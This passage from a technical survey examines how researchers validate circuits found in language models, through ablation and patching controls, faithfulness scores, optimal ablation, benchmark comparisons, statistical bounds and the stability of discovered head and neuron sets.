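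Vaidyanathan and colleagues concede that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for every interaction, but part of that search is feasible. Testing every pair among 26 shortlisted heads takes 325 joint runs per prompt, and testing every triple takes 2,600. Those runs would find a two-of-three gate within the shortlist, but would miss a gate whose heads had been excluded from the shortlist by the single-head tests.

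## Whether the set passes ablation and patching controls

A ranking, a greedy search or a soft mask returns components that score well on whatever measure the search used. A high score doesn't yet show that these components drive the behaviour. They might matter for almost everything the model does, or they might produce the answer only with help from others. Researchers therefore run further tests on the finished set. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, sort these tests by the prompt that the model reads and the components that the experimenter replaces:

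| Prompt | Intervention | Result if the set drives the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt the set | Behaviour disappears |
| Clean | Corrupt everything outside the set | Behaviour remains |
| Corrupted | Restore the set | Behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Restore everything outside the set | Behaviour stays absent |

Corrupting the set tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. To test whether it is sufficient, one can either keep the set and corrupt everything else, or restore the set's clean values in a corrupted run. The second test is much easier to pass because the restored values already include the effects of earlier components in the clean run. In the first test, the kept components have to compute their outputs from the corrupted outputs of everything outside the set.

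These tests need a comparison, because corrupting any forty components might break a behaviour. Researchers therefore repeat the test on randomly drawn sets of the same size. A set that does no better than the random ones has failed, but this comparison is easy to pass. Most components do little on any one task, so a set of components that matter for every task would also pass.

### Faithfulness and recovery

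Faithfulness puts the result of keeping a set C on a fixed scale. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define it as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m(N) is the output measure for the full model, m(C) is its value when everything outside C is ablated, and m(∅) is its value when everything is ablated. Recovery, r, is the normalised effect from the landmark experiment, measured with the whole set restored instead of one component, so 0 means that nothing returns and 1 that the clean behaviour returns in full.

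In a hypothetical test, the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt swaps the two names and gives −4, and so does the clean prompt with every component corrupted. Keeping only the set gives 2, and restoring the set in the corrupted run gives 3. Then

$$f = \frac{2 + 4}{4 + 4} = 0.75, \qquad r = \frac{3 + 4}{4 + 4} = 0.875$$

Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's without subtracting a baseline. For the same hypothetical set, that gives 2/4, or 0.5. The two definitions agree only if the fully ablated model's logit difference is 0.

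Components outside the set can still affect the behaviour even when faithfulness is near 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that the gap between the full model and the circuit is the joint noising effect of all the omitted components, so it includes every interaction among them. If one omitted component adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2, the gap is zero. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the set omits components that oppose the right answer.

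### A set that passes every test but omits a backup

Suppose A and B form an OR gate, and the behaviour also needs a third component, D. The set {A, D} passes all four patching tests:

- Corrupting A and D removes the behaviour, because nothing can replace D.
- Keeping A and D preserves it, because A alone satisfies the gate.
- Restoring A and D in a corrupted run brings it back.
- Restoring only B leaves it absent, because D is still corrupted.

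The set still omits B. Someone who edits A in order to change the behaviour will find that B keeps it going.

Wang and colleagues designed their three criteria for circuits to address this problem. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the components in C are active, and let M be the full model.

- **Faithfulness.** The gap |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness.** For every subset K of C, the gap |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small.
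- **Minimality.** For every component v in C, there is some subset K of the others for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

A circuit is complete if it and the full model respond alike when the same components are removed from both. The circuit {A, D} is incomplete because removing A leaves it with only D, and it fails, while the full model still works through B. The backup name movers belong in the indirect-object circuit for the same reason. The full model lost only 5% of its logit difference when the three name movers were knocked out, and a circuit without the backups would have lost much more.

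The minimality criterion excludes useless components that the completeness criterion would let in, but it allows redundant ones. In the set {A, B, D}, removing B has no effect while A works, but removing B after A destroys the behaviour, so B meets the criterion. Under the usual definition, a minimal set has no member that can be removed without affecting the behaviour, so either A or B would have to go.

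A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check completeness on all of them. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets chosen by a greedy search to make the gap as large as possible. They reported that the criteria supported their circuit but also revealed shortcomings in it. A completeness check can miss failures on subsets it doesn't test, and finding the subsets that expose them requires another search over combinations.

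### Decisions over clinical notes

In *Characterize then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) ran removal, restoration and keep-only tests on the same kind of decision, with two types of control set. Qwen3-14B, a language model with 1,600 attention heads, read hospital discharge summaries and assigned diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651 in its prompt. It wrote each code, such as N18.9, one character at a time, so each step in choosing a code was a choice of one token. The first letter gives the chapter, a broad clinical area. A later character may distinguish the code from a similar one the model has already mentioned, such as N18.1. Saha Roy calls the choice of such a character a contrastive decision.

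The model was a poor coder. Its micro-F1, a score that penalises both missed and wrong codes and has a maximum of 1, was 0.168. The study therefore explains what the model chose, whether or not the choice was right. It measures each choice by a margin, the logit of the chosen token minus a pooled score for its competitors:

$$\text{margin} = \text{logit}(\text{chosen}) - \log \sum_{c} e^{\text{logit}(c)}$$

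For the removal test, Saha Roy replaced the outputs of a set of heads with their averages over the same note, only at the position where the model was about to write the token. The test measures the share of the margin that disappears, and a share above 1 means the competitors now score higher than the token. For the restoration test, Saha Roy inserted the heads' outputs from the original note into another patient's note, at a point where the model had written a different token. Saha Roy also copied over the input token at that position, so restoring all 1,600 heads reproduces the original margin exactly, which makes a recovery of 1 the ceiling.

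Saha Roy also ran a control for how the heads were chosen. At positions in ordinary prose, where the model was not deciding on any code, Saha Roy picked a random letter as the "choice" and measured every head's effect on it. A standard significance test flagged 309 heads as helping and 282 as opposing. Some heads sharpen or flatten the scores of all letters wherever they act, so they appear to matter for any decision. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's effect at these prose positions from its effect at real decisions before ranking the heads. When half of the prose positions were used to check the other half, the corrected procedure flagged no heads.

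The table shows the median results for the chapter letter over 100 reasoning traces. "Top" sets come from the start of the corrected ranking and "bottom" sets from the end.

| Heads | Removal, top | Removal, random | Removal, bottom | Recovery, top | Recovery, random | Recovery, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
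| 16 | 0.88 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.76 | 0.02 | −0.48 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.09 | 1.57 | 0.96 | 0.09 | −0.33 |

Eight heads, 0.5% of the total, carry most of the decision in both tests. They beat random sets on 95 of the 100 traces for removal and on all 100 for recovery. The median margin was about 6.0 in the original note and −8.7 in the other patient's. A recovery of 0.67 between those two values gives

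$$-8.7 + 0.67 \times (6.0 + 8.7) \approx 1.1$$

so in a typical case eight heads are just enough to overturn the other note's choice.

The bottom-ranked sets were a much harder control than the random ones. In small numbers, these heads oppose the decision, and removing them strengthens it. But removing the bottom 100 reduces the margin by 1.57, almost as much as the 1.60 from removing the top 100. At that size, the removal test can't show that the ranking found the right heads, although a comparison with random sets alone would suggest it had. Saha Roy attributes the damage to heads with large general effects. Restoration still separates the two sets clearly, with 0.96 for the top set and −0.33 for the bottom set.

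For contrastive decisions, ablating the top eight heads removed 0.63 of the margin, and patching them recovered 0.69. Patching the top three recovered only 0.05. Much of this jump probably comes from the ranking rather than from strong interaction between heads. Saha Roy had ordered the heads by a gradient estimate, and exact ablation later moved the sixth and seventh heads to first and second place. The restoration test is also easier here than for chapters, because the other patient's note left the model close to neutral between the two characters, with a median margin of 0.4 against the original choice.

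None of these sets passed the strictest test. When Saha Roy kept each note's top heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with averages, the margin fell to about −0.6 times its original value, so the competitors scored higher. This happened at every set size up to 100. Saha Roy argues that averaging some 1,560 heads removes the general processing that any decision needs, and that restoration is the proper test of sufficiency. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the study shows only that a few heads can transfer a decision into a model that is otherwise running normally, not that they can make one alone.

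### What to write in place of a removed component

If averages caused the failure, a better replacement value might have avoided it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways that overwriting a component can hurt a model. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing occurs when the replacement gives later components false information, either by making one prompt look like another or by conflicting with what the rest of the model has computed. A measure of the component's importance should exclude the effects of spoofing.

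Suppose a component's value is 0 on half of all prompts and 1 on the other half, and the model simply outputs that value. The loss is the squared error against the intact model. Replacing the value with 0 everywhere gives an error of 1 on half the prompts, for an average loss of 0.5. Using the value from a randomly chosen prompt also gives an average loss of 0.5, because it is wrong half the time. Using 0.5 everywhere gives an error of 0.5 on every prompt, for an average loss of 0.25. All three replacements destroy the same information, so the additional 0.25 under the first two comes from outputting the opposite of the correct value on half the prompts.

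Li and Janson propose using whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{loss}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M_A(x, a)$ is the model's output on prompt x with component A fixed at a. No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower loss than the best constant. The loss of a random replacement, for instance, is the average of the losses for the values it might take, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. In the example the best constant is the mean, but in a non-linear network it usually isn't, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent.

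The comparison covers six ways of replacing the values of attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's value with the one it takes on a matching prompt with different names. For the median component, the middle column shows how much of the damage measured by each method remains when the component's value is replaced with the optimal constant instead.

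| Replacement | Share of damage left with the optimal constant | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Average over task prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matching counterfactual prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Replacing a typical component's output with zero does about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant, and using the mean does about three times as much. If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, most of the effect measured by zero ablation is unrelated to the information the component carries. Counterfactual values come close to the optimum, but they need a well-matched second prompt, and they can leak information because that prompt shares most of its words with the original.

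Optimal constants make a removal test stricter, because a badly chosen replacement can't explain the remaining damage, but they make a keep-only test easier for the set to pass. The constants can't supply whether "Mary" or "John" is right on a particular prompt, but they can supply anything that all the prompts share, such as the fact that the next word is a name. The best constants also depend on which other components are missing, so ACDC would have to fit new ones for every candidate circuit, which is impractical. A soft mask can learn the constants and the set together.

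### How far faithfulness scores can move

Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues retested this circuit and found that the score depends on choices that papers often treat as details. Other reasonable set-ups gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating with values from single prompts gave lower scores than ablating with averages, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at positions outside the circuit. Cutting individual connections gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole heads. The set-up that best matched the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

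The circuit's score also depends on how it is averaged over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues also got a higher score on the real circuit when they divided first, with some prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so high and low scores were partly cancelling out. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the mean.

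The correct circuit can even depend on what value replaces an ablated activation. One of the small Tracr models, compiled from a known program, computes what proportion of the letters so far are "x". Its attention head uses a connection from the input that carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so swapping in the value from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. If the value is set to zero instead, the position information is lost, and the connection does belong. In earlier tests on such models, three search methods had scored lower because they missed connections of this kind. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits using the same replacement as the searches, all three methods recovered them perfectly.

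Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, the set must include everything the model needs to name the right person, including whatever makes it predict a name at all. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the set only has to explain how the model picks between the names. Neither method is wrong, but their scores can't be compared. The seven earlier circuit studies they surveyed each used a different combination of ablation choices.

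### States the model never reaches

Even values from real prompts can combine into a state that no real prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first neuron's value from one and the second's from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. With enough pairs of prompts, patching will always produce some state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the neurons. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods of modifying internal states in real models, and all three moved the states measurably away from the natural ones.

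Leaving the natural region does no harm if later layers ignore the difference. It does harm if it switches on a part of the network that is otherwise silent. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a layer of four inputs feeds three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The network outputs "class A" if the sum of the three units is positive. Class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1).

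| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input plus the average difference between the classes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

Adding the average difference between the classes to the first B input changes the answer to A, but the change runs entirely through the third unit, which no natural input activates. The experiment therefore relies on a mechanism that the network doesn't use on natural inputs, even though the result seems to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises class A.

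Ordinary patching can do the same in this network. Copying the first value of (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1, 0) gives (1, 1, 1, 0), where the third unit is 1 and the sum is 2, four times the largest natural value. Sets are more prone to this than single components because they allow many more mixtures of old and new values. This may partly explain why the neuron sets of Yan and colleagues shifted the odds between two pronouns so much further than changing the whole prompt did.

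A patched state can also look harmless until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a second input that normally has to reach 1 to trigger a third answer, class C. After the patch, 0.75 is enough, so an experimenter who tests only smaller values sees no side effect. They recommend reporting how far patched states stray from natural ones and repeating the test in varied contexts, though they concede that nobody can test every context. They also trained a patching method to stay closer to natural states. On a synthetic task, methods that strayed less transferred better to unfamiliar classes, but a patch that stays close can still switch on a silent unit. They have no general rule for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

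### A benchmark across set sizes

Scores depend so heavily on the set-up that search methods need to be compared on a fixed one. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark supplies fixed prompts, matching corrupted prompts and a scoring rule. Its four tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark also tests submissions on a private set, which for indirect object identification uses names absent from the public data.

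A method submits circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The benchmark ablates everything outside each circuit with values from the corrupted prompt, computes the faithfulness f, and summarises the curve over size k in two numbers:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a circuit performs better, so a method can raise its score by leaving out components that oppose the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely a circuit matches the full model, so it penalises circuits that do better than the model as well as those that do worse. Mueller and colleagues separate the two because earlier papers used "faithfulness" for both performing well and matching the model.

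The table gives CMD (0 is best) in the three cases where Mueller and colleagues could run every method. The last column comes from a model they trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the chance that a method scores a connection inside that circuit above one outside it, so higher is better.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
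|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Ranking of whole components, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.62 |

Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), a mask-learning method by Li and Janson, estimates a probability of keeping each connection while many others are fully or partly ablated. It roughly tied with EAP-IG on indirect objects, did worse on multiple choice and did slightly better on the known circuit. EAP-IG had the best average over all tasks and models, and UGS needed too much memory for the larger models. This is more evidence that a good single-score ranking is hard to beat, but it is limited evidence about joint learning in general because it covers one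 mask method on two small models.

Exact patching did worst on Qwen of the real methods in the table, although it measures each connection without approximation. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain the result. They add that it tests connections one at a time, so it may not predict what happens when many are missing. But gradient rankings have the same weakness and did far better.

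Rankings of whole components also did poorly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, so a set of components can never score as sparse as a set of chosen connections. We therefore can't tell from the table whether heads or neurons are the wrong units for someone who only wants a list of parts to edit.

The scores barely reflect performance on very sparse sets, which most searches are meant to find. Size enters both integrals on a linear scale, so circuits with up to 10% of the connections account for only a tenth of the total. A method whose circuits failed completely at 1% of the connections and below, but matched the model perfectly from 2% upwards, would score a CMD of about 0.014, among the best results in the table. In GPT-2 small, 1% is already about 325 connections. The benchmark also runs only the keep-only test, so the set {A, D} from the OR-gate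 example would get a perfect score even though it omits its backup.

The choice of replacement value also mattered here. When EAP estimated the effect of optimal constants instead of corrupted values, its CMD on indirect objects in GPT-2 small rose from 0.03 to 0.30, about the same as with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark ablates with corrupted values. The result therefore shows how much a method gains when its search and its test use the same replacement, and isn't evidence against optimal constants.

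Later in 2025, other teams competed on the benchmark in a shared task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), two strategies worked particularly well for finding circuits. Some teams combined the scores of several methods, and others filtered out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable.

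## Whether the set holds on new data and is the only one

A search keeps the set with the highest score, and some of that score is usually luck. Suppose an experimenter draws 1,000 random sets and averages each set's effect over 44 prompts. Every set has a true average effect of 0.03, but its effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average over 44 prompts then has a standard error of

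$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{44}} \approx 0.015$$

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 1,000 averages lies about 3.24 standard errors above the true value. The top-scoring set therefore scores about 0.079, more than twice its true effect of 0.03, which is its expected score on new prompts.

A real search usually finds a set that is better than average, but by less than it appears. If the true effects also vary between sets with a standard deviation of 0.015, the best-scoring set scores about 0.099 on the 44 prompts and about 0.065 on new ones. The bias is smaller when sets share components, because their errors are then correlated. This bias may have inflated the random baseline of Yan and colleagues, which was the best of 1,000 sets on 44 prompts.

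Choosing a set on one group of prompts and scoring it once on another removes this bias, because the second group had no influence on the choice. The bias returns if the experimenter scores twenty penalty settings on the second group and reports the best, so tuning the penalty requires a third group.

### Testing published circuits

A score on held-out data still needs a standard for passing. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier work.

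The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt. A circuit fails if the data show that its chance of outscoring the model is below 40% or above 60%. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining components' scores still depend statistically on the full model's scores. If they do, some information about the task is outside the circuit.

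The minimality test looks for unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and measure how much the score changes when they remove a connection from one of those paths. They then measure the change from removing each of the circuit's own connections. The circuit fails if the data show that the change for one of its connections does not exceed 90% of the changes for the random paths.

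| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python docstrings | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the last two circuits, indirect-object and Greater-Than, come from GPT-2 small, and they fail every test. The others come from much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, with little effect on how well they matched the model. Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

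The failures are stronger evidence than the passes. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever the data are too weak to show a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit whose logit difference is 5 too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the other half would pass.

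### Bounds that allow for repeated checking

Researchers also bias a result by checking it as it comes in and stopping when it looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides confidence intervals that allow for this. The simplest version, for a number of prompts n fixed in advance and a score between 0 and 1, uses Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average lies within

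$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. If the experimenter picks the best of K sets on the same prompts, a simple correction replaces δ with δ/K. For δ = 5% and a margin of 0.05, the formula gives:

| Sets under consideration | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| One, chosen beforehand | 738 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 |
| All sets of ten heads in GPT-2 small | About 7,600 |

The number of prompts needed grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of K. With 7,600 prompts, a researcher could in principle search every set of ten heads and know each score to within 0.05. The same search with 44 prompts would have a margin of 0.66, which is useless for scores between 0 and 1.

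To allow repeated checking, Asiaee divides δ among all possible stopping points, giving the check after n prompts a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ, so the intervals hold at every check simultaneously. After 2,000 prompts, this widens the margin from 0.030 to 0.070.

A second construction narrows the interval again by testing each possible average m with an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each prompt, bets on whether the score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 units, so the interval excludes any m against which the gambler reaches 20. When scores vary little, it excludes wrong values of m after fewer prompts. On the indirect-object task, this method gave a margin of about 0.005 after 2,000 prompts. In coverage checks, the betting intervals contained the true value in 93%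 to 100% of runs, depending on the setting, so the lowest figure is below the 95% level used in the main experiments.

Asiaee's method also lets an experimenter test likely failures more often. Suppose a set fails on one recognisable kind of intervention, which makes up 1% of the planned tests. The experimenter draws 70% of the tests as planned and takes the other 30% from that kind, so 30.7% of the tests fail. Weighting each result by its planned probability divided by its actual one, 0.01/0.307 for the failures, brings the estimated failure rate back to 1%. The method still works if the experimenter uses earlier results to choose the next test, but it is better for finding failures than for reducing the number of tests. In one experiment with a digit classifier, it took 131 tests to show a fidelity of 0.90, compared with 64 for ordinary sampling.

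These guarantees apply only to the population of prompts and interventions that the experimenter specified. In the digit classifier, Asiaee kept 256 of 512 hidden units and compared the reduced network with the original while swapping in values from another image. The two agreed in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of a swap, and in 69% when the chance was 50%.

A certified score doesn't show that a set is unique either. Asiaee tested five indirect-object circuits, with 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads, by restoring the heads' clean values in corrupted runs. All five had a certified recovery of at least 0.95. The score counts recoveries above 1 as exactly 1, so it also hides any overshooting.

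### How much the set changes with the data

A set can keep its score on new prompts even when a new search would choose different components. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated searches with EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients ranking, on altered datasets. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 have an index of 0.56.

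| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the same prompts with repeats | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from a related source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions. The paraphrase row leaves out subject-verb agreement, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

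Some of the instability comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured connections in GPT-2 small by exact patching, the standard deviation of a typical connection's effect across prompts was about half its mean. The gradient estimates from plain EAP varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces both kinds of noise, but connections near the cut-off can still move in or out of the circuit when their scores change slightly. The Jaccard index counts such a swap as heavily as the loss of the most important connection, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stable core might exist. They tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its mean index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets.

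Better scoring can remove some of the noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) points out that EAP-IG multiplies a component's total change by its average slope, even if most of the change happens where the slope is near zero. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in one step, where the slope is 0, and by 0.1 in the next, where the slope is 10. The output changes by 1, but EAP-IG gives 1 × 5 = 5. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change that occurs there, which gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. In repeated searches on samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

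It did not remove the differences between sentence templates. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with large overlaps within each group and almost none between them. They report that circuits also differed between templates in Pythia-160M and on the other two tasks. In one case, they patched a circuit that had encouraged plural verbs on one prompt into a run on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

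This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. The results probably differ because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, whereas Wu and colleagues chose one for each prompt. An average over a fixed mixture of templates can be stable even if no single template uses the resulting circuit. Testing on held-out prompts from the same templates would not reveal this problem, so a stricter test holds out entire templates.

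### Different circuits that fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues also varied the search settings while keeping the data fixed. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG produced a circuit with 28 connections and another produced one with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, but their errors were 19% and 20%, so the errors give no reason to prefer either one. The other two tasks are less informative because every circuit there disagreed with the model on at least 69% of the prompts.

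Méloux and colleagues distinguish this kind of instability from non-identifiability, where no amount of data could single out one explanation. Unstable results are compatible with non-identifiability but don't prove it, since a larger sample or a better estimator might yield a single circuit. Méloux and colleagues cite their earlier work for the stronger claim that several incompatible explanations can meet the field's usual criteria equally well.

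Backup components allow more than one set to preserve the behaviour. In the earlier example, D needs either A or B, so {A, D} and {B, D} both preserve it, and testing on more prompts will not show that one is better.

Explanations of what a component does can conflict as well. Suppose a head in the indirect-object task is active whenever the first of two names is the right answer. In these prompts, the first name is the answer exactly when the second name is repeated, so the head could be detecting either fact. Distinguishing them requires a prompt with a third name, so that repeating the second leaves two possible answers.

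### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

A set might also recur on every prompt because the model needs it for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore measures both consistency (whether the same components recur across prompts for one task) and specificity (whether the components differ between tasks).

The experiments covered two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard school science questions. For each task, the search used 1,000 prompts and the accuracy test used 200 others.

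On each prompt, they scored every part of the model and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts kept on at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and once with individual MLP neurons. They scored the parts with EAP-IG and RelP, which replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified backward calculation.

| Parts and scoring | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
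|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Reuse is the median share of the components selected on a prompt that belong to the task's circuit. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by zeroing the circuit instead of a matched random set, as a share of the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when Li and Subramani zero its own circuit, minus the average loss when they zero another task's. With heads and blocks scored by EAP-IG, zeroing the circuit for science questions hurt addition about as much as zeroing addition's own circuit. Zeroing neuron circuits hurt their own task much more than other tasks, but those circuits contained very few of the neurons selected on any one prompt.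 Replacing values with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

Using heads and MLP blocks as the components almost guarantees some of these results. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% contains 24 components. For addition, an average of 23.7 of the 24 that EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22, so circuits made almost entirely of MLP blocks have to overlap, even for unrelated tasks. Zeroing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks would also probably ruin any task. This explanation is weaker for Llama and Qwen, where heads make up most of the circuit.

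Li and Subramani also split pairs of circuits into the parts both tasks shared and the parts only one used. For this test, they kept only parts that appeared on every prompt. Zeroing the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. The parts exclusive to the addition circuit accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, zeroing the exclusive parts damaged other tasks about as much as their own, or more.

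In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads gave the start-of-text marker 7.9 times as much attention as the rest of the prompt, whatever the task. Such parts can pass a necessity test without revealing anything about how the model adds numbers.

The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23. A set that holds on new prompts may therefore still depend heavily on the method that found it.

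### Whether a small set can explain a behaviour

Researchers disagree over how to respond to these results. Some argue that an explanation should provide a small set. A researcher can inspect, edit and test a set of eight heads, whereas a table of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and their effects doesn't simplify the model. They also have a technical reason to expect small sets. A layer can carry out more operations than it has neurons by letting operations share neurons, but with the known ways of doing this, the operations interfere unless only a few are active on any one input. On this view, a search that returns a huge set has probably used the wrong unit or too broad a task. Saha Roy's result, in which eight of 1,600 heads carried most of a diagnostic decision, fits this expectation.

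The opposing argument is that a search with a size limit returns a small set whatever the model does. Suppose 100 heads each add 0.04 to a logit difference of 4. A search limited to ten heads returns ten with a joint effect of 0.4, and the list doesn't show that the other ninety contribute just as much. "Few operations" is also relative, since a model with tens of thousands of neurons could use hundreds of them on every prompt and still count as sparse. If every head contributes to an answer, the correct explanation may include all of them, and a search that finds no small set has not failed.

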